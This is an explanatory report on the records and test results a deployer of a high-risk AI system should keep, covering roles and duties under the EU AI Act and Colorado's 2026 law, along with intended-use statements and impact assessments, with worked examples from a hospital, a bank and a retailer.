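# Records and test results that a deployer of a high-risk AI system should hold

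## Deployers, high-risk systems and the need for a separate set of records

The deployer of an AI system is the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a hospital, bank or employer. The provider is the organisation that built the system or had it built. The two are often different, and the deployer may know the system mainly through a contract, a login and a manual. When a system helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or an operation, its mistakes can do serious harm. Afterwards, a regulator, a court, a patient's family or the deployer's own board will want to know what the deployer used the system for, how well it worked there, which failures staff knew about, who was monitoring it and who could have stopped it. The provider cannot answer most of these questions, but the deployer can if it kept records.

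No single law prescribes the full set. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in 2026, requires some of these records, and standards and official guidelines recommend others. A few are included only by inference, because it is hard to see how anyone could answer those questions without them.

### Who counts as what

The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a provider as any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. It defines a deployer as any person or body that uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. A bank that builds a credit model for its own loan officers is both, because putting a system into service includes starting to use it oneself. American documents tend to call the organisation that builds the system the "developer",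 as *AI System Documentation* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) does.

In everyday use, "high-risk" means roughly that a system's use can seriously affect people's health, safety, rights or access to things they need. The Act makes it a legal category, and the European Commission's text of *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can fall into it.

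One group of high-risk AI systems consists of regulated products and their safety components. EU safety legislation must already cover the product and must require an outside body to check it before sale. Under the 2026 amendments, marked up in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a component has a "safety function" if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property.

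The other route is the list of uses in Annex III of the Act. It covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE. The high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

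A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later human assessment. The law firm Hogan Lovells, summarising the Commission's draft guidance in *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), gives the example of a tool that only verifies a candidate's professional accreditation against an official register. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider also cannot claim the exemption merely because a human makes the final decision, since human oversight does not change the system's purpose. A provider that thinks its listed system is not high-risk must write down why before selling it.

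The category therefore depends on the use, and the same language model can be high-risk in a recruitment office and unregulated in a marketing department. But the provider mostly defines that use, because the Act's term "intended purpose" means the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A deployer may plan a narrower or quite different use, which the provider's documents will not show.

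### What each side knows

Under the European Commission's text of *Annex IV*, the provider's file holds the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, where the training data came from and how people labelled it, the test procedures and metrics, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Most of this stays with the provider, but the deployer must receive the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, these must cover at least the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and the circumstances that could change it, known risks, oversight measures, maintenance needs, and any changes the provider has planned in advance. The provider has to include performance for particular groups of people and details of the data only "when appropriate".

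Unlike the provider, the deployer has access to its own data, its staff and their habits, its procedures and, eventually, the outcomes. *Recital 93*, on ai-act-law.eu, gives this as a reason for putting duties on deployers. It says that deployers can spot significant risks nobody foresaw during development, because they know more precisely how they will use the system and whom it will affect.

A stylised case from Schnurr illustrates the division. A hospital buys a system that scores a patient's risk, before surgery, of dying within 30 days or suffering a major complication. It then connects the score to other vendors' systems. One suggests how much anaesthetic to give. Another monitors patients on the ward, with tighter alarm thresholds for those the score marks as high-risk and looser ones for the rest. A further system, for beds and discharges, uses the ward system's output.

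The score's vendor then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent population. Accuracy for elderly patients improves, and the vendor's paperwork is in order because it had declared this kind of update in advance. But the ward system, which has not been changed, is now receiving scores that may fall outside the range its own vendor validated, so it may miss deteriorating patients.

The vendor of the score could not have written the record that matters here, because the connection to the ward alarms exists only in this hospital's set-up. The vendor also cannot know how the hospital handles a missing blood test or whether surgeons look at the score. The hospital cannot reconstruct the training data or explain why the vendor chose to predict one outcome over another, so anything it wrote on those points would be copied from the vendor's marketing material. A commenter quoted by NTIA aptly described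 the deployer's share of the records as covering what it deployed, what changed between development and deployment, and what problems came up.

### Policies, records and evidence

Organisations that keep files on their AI systems often fill them with policies, which set out what should happen, rather than records of what did happen to a particular version of the system on a particular date. Evidence is whatever makes a particular claim believable, so whether a document counts as evidence depends on the claim.

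Suppose the hospital has a policy that an anaesthetist reviews every low-risk score before surgery. An entry showing that a named anaesthetist opened a patient's score at 9.40 on Tuesday and raised it is a record. A month of such entries, with the missing ones counted, is decent evidence that anaesthetists look at the scores. The entries show very little about whether the reviews catch dangerous mistakes, because someone who clicks through sixty scores in ten minutes also leaves a complete set of entries. To show that the reviews catch such mistakes, the hospital would have to compare the scores reviewers changed, and those they left unchanged, with what later happened to the patients.

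The signed policy is evidence too, but only that somebody approved a policy.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on what people can and cannot obtain when they bring a dispute over an AI system, draws a similar distinction. It separates documentation, which reveals design decisions and organisational knowledge, from logs and other traces of operation, which it treats as the primary source on how people use a system and how it behaves. A deployer with extensive documentation but no logs can therefore show little beyond what it intended to do. Logs alone are also insufficient, because a log entry cannot show whether the event it records fell within the approved use.

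### When a deployer becomes the provider

The division of labour so far assumes that each party stays in its role. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market (a contract may allocate the duties differently);
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
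- changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is easy to recognise, but substantial modification is harder. It means a change that the provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes very probably amount to a substantial modification.

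Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to every job it advertises, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings screen. Lowering the cut-off changes who gets an interview, even though the code and training data stay the same. Whether any of these changes is "substantial" depends largely on which changes the vendor's assessment anticipated, and the vendor has some freedom in deciding how broadly to define them. A deployer can check its plans against the pre-declared changes in the instructions for use, which is a good reason to keep the edition that came with its version of the tool.

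When the provider role changes hands, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, that help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, the known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A provider that has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one does not have to give this help.

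### A language model that ranks applicants

Suppose a company licenses a general-purpose language model system and builds a small recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the model a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist with a justification for each candidate. Although the company has not trained or altered the model, Schnurr concludes that it has become the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general system a listed purpose. The company is also the deployer, because it uses the tool on its own applicants.

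The company therefore owes both sets of records but would struggle to write one of them. It can document its template, its tests and its reasons for ranking as it does, but not how someone else trained the model. If the vendor's terms clearly rule out high-risk uses, the opt-out frees the vendor from handing over documentation under that rule. A separate paragraph of Article 25 requires component suppliers and providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and assistance needed, and it has no such opt-out. Schnurr considers it unclear whether a vendor that has excluded high-risk uses could still owe help under that paragraph.

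The vendor may not have the answers either. In a companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) notes that a company selling a system built on another company's model may lack full access to information about that model, and gives the example of Microsoft offering its Copilot assistant on top of OpenAI's GPT model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the same dependence from the model's maker through the company that builds the hiring software to the HR department. An applicant may then ask the HR department to explain its decision.

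The employer's position changes again when HR staff use a chat assistant instead of a dedicated hiring tool. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the rules. The new-purpose rule reaches only systems not already classified as high-risk, so an employer whose staff rank candidates with such an assistant would probably stay a deployer. Oddly, it seems that the same use would make the employer a provider if the vendor had carefully excluded hiring. The draft is not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines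 on Article 25, so this reading could change.

It is even less certain how the law treats milder uses, such as when staff rank candidates by hand and ask the assistant only to summarise CVs or to list candidates' skills and degrees side by side. Schnurr thinks the law leaves such cases unclear and worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. His paper belongs to a series that had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold, though the uncertainty is evident from the Act's wording. He also discusses agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision, which could take on a high-risk task without anyone having decided to use them for it.

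A deployer in any of these positions would do well to keep a short, dated note of which role it believes it holds, why, and which version of the vendor's terms it relied on, and to review the note whenever the settings, the purpose or the underlying model changes. The European Commission's text of *Article 26*, which lists deployers' duties, does not require such a note. But writing one takes little effort, and a company that has become a provider without noticing will also lack many of the other records a provider needs.

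### The records themselves

Five records matter most in a deployer's set. Each has to specify the version of the system it describes, or the hospital in the earlier example could use tests of its old risk score to defend the new one.

- The intended-use statement gives the task, people, setting and limits within which the deployer will use the system.
- Edge-case test results show how the system performs on the deployer's own data, including rare or unusual cases in which it may fail.
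- The red-team report covers a deliberate search for harmful failures and misuse, with the findings, fixes and retests.
- The monitoring plan fixes what staff measure after launch, how often, and at what threshold a named person acts.
- The record of decision rights names who may approve, change, overrule, suspend or restart the system.

Three more support them:

- The impact assessment, written before use, identifies who could come to harm, how, and what the deployer will do about it.
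- Logs are the automatic record of events that the system produces while it runs.
- Incident records describe what went wrong, what staff did about it and whom they told.

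## What laws and standards require deployers to keep

Article 26 of the AI Act requires every deployer of a high-risk system to keep only one of those eight records, the logs. Most of the article prescribes conduct, such as monitoring the system or telling workers about it, and leaves deployers to work out how to prove they did so. Colorado's new law on automated decisions instead requires deployers to keep whatever records they reasonably need to demonstrate compliance, but gives only a few examples. Under either law, a deployer that keeps only the records specifically named will struggle to show that it met the other requirements.

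### When the EU duties begin

The start dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Accounts differ on when the EU adopted it, probably because Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, is dated 8 July. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

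Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. According to the regulation's preamble, application was postponed because the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing and supervising systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If an employer starts using a CV-screening tool in 2026 and the vendor never significantly changes the design, the employer could still be using it in 2031 without having to keep any Article 26 records for it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design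 doesn't change.

An employer relying on this exemption would have to show when the tool went into service and what has changed since. If the vendor updates the software over the internet, the employer would need to collect the vendor's release notes from the start.

The amendments also stop the Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's separate machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the Act's rules on system design, quality management, providers' logs, post-market monitoring and serious incidents, but they need not reflect Article 26. A factory that uses an AI safety component in a press may therefore never have to keep the Article 26 records for it.

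Article 4 sets a softer duty that already applies to all deployers, not just those with high-risk systems. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but since July 2026 it has required them to take measures that support AI literacy. A dated list of who received what training is the obvious evidence of those measures.

### Article 26, duty by duty

Under the European Commission's text of Article 26, a deployer must take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to use the system according to its instructions. A measure could be a locked setting or a training session, and this duty does not require a document. To prove compliance, though, a deployer needs the instructions for its version of the system and its own intended-use statement to compare with them.

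The deployer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A manager could assign them orally, and the article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures indicated by the provider. In practice, the deployer needs a dated list of names or roles, with each person's training and powers. The list should include powers because a certificate showing that the hospital's anaesthetist took a course on the risk score doesn't show whether she may switch the score off at night without asking the IT department.

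Where the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. This duty makes more sense when applied to inputs over time than to a single case, since one applicant's CV cannot be representative. If a hospital's risk score is meant for all surgical patients but blood results are routinely missing for emergency admissions, the hospital has a problem with its inputs even if each entry is correct. The natural record is a list of the fields the deployer supplies, the source of each, and the results of its checks for missing or implausible values. Where the vendor draws on its own data, the deployer can note that it does not control them.

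Article 26 does not require a deployer to test the system, whether by measuring its accuracy on the deployer's own cases before use or by looking for failures. The 2026 amendments make it easier to test for bias by allowing deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct it. Deployers may do this only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under safeguards, and the new provision does not require them to look for bias.

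The deployer must monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the duty depends heavily on what the provider wrote. If the provider of the surgical risk score tells hospitals only to watch for unusual outputs, a hospital can comply without ever examining how the score affects its ward alarms. Banks and other financial institutions subject to internal-governance rules under EU financial law meet the monitoring duty by following those rules.

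Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to have a monitoring plan, which forms part of the provider's technical documentation. Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention one. The Commission must publish guidance on the provider's plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027. Deployers could borrow the template's structure, although it will be written for providers.

If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator). If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it must follow the incident reporting rules that normally apply to providers.

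The text does not require an incident file, but a deployer would struggle to show that it acted "immediately" without a record of when someone first noticed the problem, whom the deployer told and when, and when it stopped using the system. Read literally, the suspension duty covers only risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions. A deployer that has not followed them is already in breach of its first duty, which is to do so, and would be unwise to treat the gap in the wording as permission to keep using the system.

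Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to internal-governance rules under financial law keep the logs with the documentation that law already requires.

The six-month minimum will often be too short. An applicant whom a retailer rejects in January may not complain until September, and if the retailer kept its logs for only six months, it will have deleted them by then. The duty also covers only logs under the deployer's control. Many systems run on the vendor's servers, and a deployer whose contract gives it no access to the logs may have no duty to keep them. It will also be unable to reconstruct a disputed decision, so access to logs is worth negotiating before signing.

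An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must tell those people, including job applicants and staff, that they are subject to the system. Article 26 does not prescribe wording for these notices, so the evidence would be a dated copy of each notice and a record of who received it or where it appeared.

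Public authorities must follow the Act's registration rules. If a system they plan to use is not in the EU database, they must not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. A dated copy of the database entry would show that the authority checked.

When data-protection law requires a deployer to carry out a data protection impact assessment, Article 26 requires the deployer to use the provider's instructions for use in preparing it. Some deployers must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27.

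The Act requires the most paperwork from police forces that use AI to identify people from recorded rather than live material, which it calls "post-remote biometric identification". For a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of a crime, the force needs authorisation from a court or a binding administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. It does not need authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts. The force must document every use in the police file, show it to the authorities on request and report on its use of the system each year. If the court refuses authorisation, the force must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use, but still keep a record that the use took place.

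The drafters explicitly required documents in these police rules, which makes it harder to argue that they implied the same requirement in the article's other paragraphs. The reasons for keeping records that those paragraphs don't explicitly require are therefore mostly practical. A regulator may ask how the deployer monitored its system, and a deployer that kept no records will have only a weak answer.

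Regulators can request a deployer's records. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities in any action concerning the system. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights, including anti-discrimination bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which may request it from the deployer. An equality body investigating a hiring tool could therefore see the employer's records.

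### Standards and guidelines

A technical standard can turn a vague legal duty into a list of things to do and write down. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these standards for the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks whether a finished standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. An organisation that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the requirements the standard covers.

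By October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, was the only harmonised standard in effect for the EU AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July and it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Others are to follow on subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The risk-management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was a draft open for comment in May.

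EN 18286 is of limited direct use to a deployer. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems and links it to Article 17, which sets providers' duties. It also calls the standard a step towards showing compliance "when applying a high-risk AI system", which a hospital or retailer could easily misread as a reference to itself. A deployer can reasonably ask whether its vendor follows the standard. If the vendor says yes, that is some evidence of how it controls its design, changes and paperwork, but very little evidence of how well the system works on the deployer's own cases.

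Commission guidelines may help deployers more. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, with particular attention to smaller companies and local public authorities. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on provider and deployer obligations among the Commission's planned work for 2026. Until that guidance settles which records Article 26 implies, any list of them, including the one here, is an interpretation.

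### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's duties start. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. To materially influence a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

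The law is clearer than the EU's on whether it covers staff who use a chat assistant to summarise CVs. It does not cover a tool that only summarises or organises information for a human, provided the tool does not produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. It also excludes general chat assistants, but only if nobody markets, configures or intends them for the decisions the law covers and an acceptable-use policy forbids that use.

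If HR staff set up an assistant to rank candidates, that exclusion would no longer apply, and their employer would have to keep the records required of deployers. The employer might get no help from the assistant's developer, because a developer must provide documentation only if someone marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the system for such decisions. It is unclear whether the employer's own configuration would count.

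Where the duty does apply, the developer must make the following available to the deployer:

- the system's intended uses, and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, including circumstances in which nobody should use it;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review, where applicable;
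- the information the deployer needs for its notices to the people affected.

The developer must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time. Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that they have been published. Colorado's list does not include accuracy figures or test results, whereas the EU's instructions for use must state the expected accuracy. A Colorado deployer that wants this information may have to negotiate for it.

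For at least three years after each decision, the deployer must keep the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. These "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material changes made to reduce risks. Because these are examples rather than a minimum list, the deployer still has to decide which records a sceptical attorney general would want to see.

The developer must also keep its records for three years, but that period starts when it creates each record. Suppose a vendor releases a version in January 2027 and an employer uses it to reject an applicant in December 2029. The vendor may discard its changelog entry in January 2030, but the employer must be able to demonstrate compliance until December 2032. The employer should therefore save its own copy of the entry.

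Deployers need some of the most useful records to meet the notice requirements. Before using the technology for a decision, the deployer must notify the people concerned, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the technology's part in it. It must also offer a simple way to request more information, including the system's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used, as far as the developer has supplied this information. A retailer whose vendor updates the ranking tool halfway through a recruitment round would therefore need to know which version ranked each rejected applicant.

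People who receive an adverse decision can also have factual errors in their data corrected and can ask for "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The law requires the reviewer to have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, to be trained for the task and to consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it, and must not simply default to it. The deployer can show authority and training with two short documents. To show that reviewers do not default to the output, the deployer would need their notes and a count of how often they departed from it.

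Colorado's law has broad exemptions. If the hospital with the surgical risk score were in Colorado, it would have almost none of these duties, because the law exempts health organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, except in decisions about employment. The law would therefore apply in full if the hospital used software to choose among applicants for a nursing job. Even when exempt, the hospital would have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and more specific information if such a system helped to decide who gets financial assistance. The law also exempts medical devices overseen by the US Food and Drug Administration and insurers already covered by Colorado's rules on algorithms in insurance.

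Colorado's 2026 law replaced Senate Bill 24-205, a 2024 act that required deployers to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments. The new law requires neither, though a deployer that had begun an impact assessment may still find it useful.

The law requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the notices that follow adverse decisions and on correction and human review. The attorney general may also clarify what "materially influence" means. The duties begin on the same day, so deployers have no guaranteed time to adjust to the final rules. None of the mandatory rules deals specifically with record-keeping, and the phrase "reasonably necessary" could stay vague for years.

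Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the attorney general must, until 2030, give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if a fix seems possible. Knowing or repeated violations get no such grace period. A deployer can use the 60 days to send a notice it forgot, but it may be unable to recover a version number it never saved.

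Records also matter in lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination law, because the new act divides fault in those suits between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. An employer that expects its vendor to share liability should keep the contract, the sales presentation and any emails in which the vendor recommended a setting. Contract terms that shift liability for a party's own discriminatory acts to the other party are generally void.

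### Where the two laws overlap

In the table below, "required" means that the law names the record or obliges the deployer to produce it. "Implied" means that a deployer would find it very hard to show compliance without the record. "Absent" means that no duty in the law depends on the record. The "implied" entries are judgements, and a regulator could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Record | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
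|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | Implied by the duty to follow the instructions | Implied, mainly by the rules on liability |
| Test results on local data and edge cases | Absent | Absent |
| Red-team report | Absent | Absent |
| Monitoring plan | Implied by the duty to monitor | Absent |
| Record of decision rights | Implied by the duty to assign oversight | Implied for reviewing decisions; absent for stopping the system |
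| Impact assessment | Required of some deployers | Absent |
| Logs | Required for at least six months, if under the deployer's control | Implied; three years for records needed to show compliance |
| Incident records | Implied by the duty to report | Absent |
| Version and change history | Implied | Implied, and given as an example; three years after each decision |
| Notices to affected people | Implied by the duty to inform | Required |

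The EU and Colorado laws share a fairly small set of requirements. Under both, a deployer needs to know what it uses the system for and which version it was running, keep some record of individual decisions, name a person with the authority to overrule the output, and keep copies of what it told the people affected. The EU law also covers monitoring and incidents, while the Colorado law is more explicit about versions and sets a much longer retention period.

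A company subject to both laws cannot simply apply the longer period everywhere. The EU's six-month minimum for logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise, and a hiring tool's logs contain a lot of personal data. Colorado's similar requirement would not by itself justify keeping every European applicant's entries for three years. The company could set separate periods, or keep version histories longer than the personal data in the logs.

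Neither law requires a deployer to hold a red-team report or test results from its own cases. The EU makes the provider mainly responsible for testing. A deployer could satisfy every "required" and "implied" entry in the table without checking whether the system works on its own applicants or patients.

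## The intended-use statement and the impact assessment

A deployer learns little from tests on its own cases until it has decided which cases the system is for. It records that decision in the intended-use statement, which is the starting point for the impact assessment. For example, a bank can't know whom its credit score might hurt until it has decided whether the score will also set interest rates.

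### What an intended-use statement is

The intended-use statement records what one deployer has chosen to use a high-risk system for. The provider has already stated an intended purpose, but that purpose covers all its customers. For example, a vendor might intend its credit score for "consumer lending", while one bank uses it only for small personal loans and another also uses it for car finance.

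Many organisations also have an acceptable-use policy, which lists things staff must not do with AI tools, such as pasting customer data into a public chatbot. It usually covers many tools at once. A loan officer could follow the whole policy and still use the credit score for a purpose nobody at the bank had considered.

A model card is a short document in which a developer reports a model's intended use, performance and limitations. It overlaps with an intended-use statement, but it describes a model, and the same model can be used in both a lending tool and a marketing tool. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes separate documentation templates for data, models and applications. The people responsible for an application describe its intended use and limits, and refer to the model's documentation instead of copying it. A deployer can do the same with the vendor's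 model card.

### Writing a statement that staff could violate

No law lists the fields of an intended-use statement. The ten below reflect a judgement about what someone would need in order to tell whether a particular use was inside the limits. The example is an invented bank that buys a credit-scoring system.

| Field | Vague entry | Entry that staff could violate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Support lending | Estimate the chance that an applicant will miss three payments in the first year |
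| Decision affected | Credit decisions | Whether to grant an unsecured personal loan of €1,000 to €15,000, but not its interest rate |
| People covered | Customers | Adults who have held an account at the bank for at least 12 months |
| Setting | All channels | Online applications handled by the central lending team |
| Inputs | Relevant data | The 14 fields in the attached list, with no postcode and no free text |
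| Role of the output | Advisory | An officer sees the score and makes the decision; the software refuses nobody by itself |
| Excluded uses | Misuse | Mortgages, business loans, debt collection, cuts to existing credit limits |
| System version | Current version | Release 4.2, with the settings saved on 3 March 2028 |
| Owner | The business | Head of consumer lending |
| Review date | Periodically | 1 September 2028, or before any new release goes live |

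The vague entries would be true of almost any bank, so nobody could use them to show that this bank had departed from its intended use. The precise entries can be checked against the logs. A search should show if an officer has scored a €20,000 loan or someone has added postcodes to the inputs, either of which would make an entry false.

The statement can also be too precise. If it restricts the tool to office hours for no reason, staff will violate it every week without harming anyone, and they will learn to ignore the rest of it. It makes more sense to limit use to the conditions the evidence covers. For example, the bank might require 12 months of account history because it has only checked the score on customers with at least that much. It should write the reason next to the limit, or somebody will eventually remove the limit to win more business.

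Lucaj and colleagues argue that organisations should treat each version of their documentation as unchangeable, so that they can reconstruct past results. When the bank raises its ceiling to €20,000, it should likewise issue a new dated statement and keep the old one, because an applicant who complains about an April refusal needs the statement that applied then.

### Checking it against the instructions for use

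The bank can compare its statement with the vendor's instructions, and most of the fields have a counterpart in the European Commission's text of Article 13. The task should fall within the vendor's intended purpose. The inputs should match any input data specifications the vendor considered appropriate to provide. The role of the output should fit the oversight measures and any guidance on interpreting the score. The excluded uses should include any foreseeable misuse the vendor warns about. The system's expected lifetime, its maintenance needs and the vendor's planned changes help to set the review date.

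Whoever does the check should file the edition they used with the result. An impact assessment questionnaire hosted by Dastra has a field for attaching that edition.

Often the instructions don't cover the bank's planned use. For example, the vendor may report the score's overall accuracy but give no results for people who moved to the country last year. The bank should then ask the vendor about that group in writing, file the answer, and mark the group as unsupported until the bank has its own test results.

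If the planned use conflicts with the instructions, the bank needs a deviation entry. This should quote the relevant passage and give the bank's alternative, its reasons, the vendor's reply, any evidence that the alternative is safe, the name of the person who approved it and the date the approval expires. Recording a deviation doesn't excuse it. Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU must follow the instructions, so a bank that records its decision to score new customers against the vendor's advice has documented its own breach. It must persuade the vendor to amend the instructions or drop the plan. Deviation entries are more useful when the instructions are ambiguous, or when the bank discovers a deviation after the fact and stops it.

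A use narrower than the vendor's purpose is normally fine and needs only a note.

### Three hard cases

A city council that gives 3,000 staff a general chat assistant can't complete the table for the assistant as a whole, because staff can ask it to do almost anything. But it can complete the table for a particular use. If the housing department has the assistant rank applications for urgent rehousing, that use should have its own statement, with the prompt template listed among the inputs. For all other uses, a further statement can allow staff to use the assistant for drafting and research, but bar them from using any output about an identifiable person to inform a decision on housing, benefits or employment unless a separate statement allows it. Staff could break that rule, but the council could find violations by sampling prompts if its contract gives it access to them.

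The council may have no instructions to check these statements against. If the vendor has consistently excluded high-risk uses, its product isn't a high-risk system and Article 13 doesn't oblige the vendor to supply instructions. The council would then have terms of service that forbid the use it is planning and perhaps a model card that doesn't mention housing.

Staff may also start using a tool for a new task. Suppose the bank's debt-collection team sees the credit score on its screens and starts using it to decide which late payers to pursue first. The score estimates whether a new applicant will fall behind. It may be poor at ranking people who are already behind, and no one has checked. The bank's statement excludes debt collection, so the bank should record this use as a violation and stop it. If the idea has merit, the team can propose a new statement and test the score on late payers.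 The bank must also check whether the new task would make the bank the provider under Article 25.

The bank already uses the score for debt collection, and the practice seems to work. Adding "and debt collection" to the existing statement would make the record accurate from then on, but it would hide the months in which the bank used the score outside its limits.

The hardest of the three is an advisory score that staff almost always follow. Suppose the bank's officers decide 1,000 applications in a quarter and depart from the score in eight. Calling the score "advisory" is then misleading, even though the officers may still be thinking about each case and agreeing because the score is good and most applications are easy. A better entry would be that the score determines the outcome unless an officer intervenes, and that officers intervened in 0.8% of cases last quarter. The records of decision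 rights should cover whether staff defer too much. For the impact assessment, the bank should assume that a wrong score leads to a wrong decision.

### Who must write an impact assessment

The AI Act's version of the impact assessment, set out in Article 27, is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The rights it covers are those in the EU's Charter, including privacy and non-discrimination. From 2 December 2027, the deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system.

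Under Article 27, as reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess any system that is high-risk because it appears on the Act's list of uses, except systems for critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do so only if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, notes that systems for detecting financial fraud don't count as credit scoring.

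This produces some odd results. The invented bank must write an assessment, and so must a city council that ranks job applicants with AI, but a private retailer that uses the same product in the same way need not. If the surgical risk score from the earlier example is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even a public hospital doesn't have to write an assessment for it, because Article 27 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk through the product route. The hospital would be wise to write a short one anyway, since the score could lead to a patient's death.

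### What Article 27 requires

The assessment has six elements. For the bank, they might look like this:

- The processes in which the deployer will use the system: the point in a loan application at which the score appears, and what happens next.
- The period and frequency of use: every online application, about 900 a month, until the contract ends in 2030.
- The people and groups its use is likely to affect in that specific context: applicants, but also co-borrowers and the families who depend on the loan.
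- The specific risks of harm to those people, taking account of the provider's instructions: the score may wrongly refuse recent immigrants because they have short credit histories. "Risk of bias" would not be specific.
- How the deployer will carry out human oversight according to the instructions: which officers review which refusals.
- What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint arrangements: who can suspend the score, and how a refused applicant gets a fresh decision.

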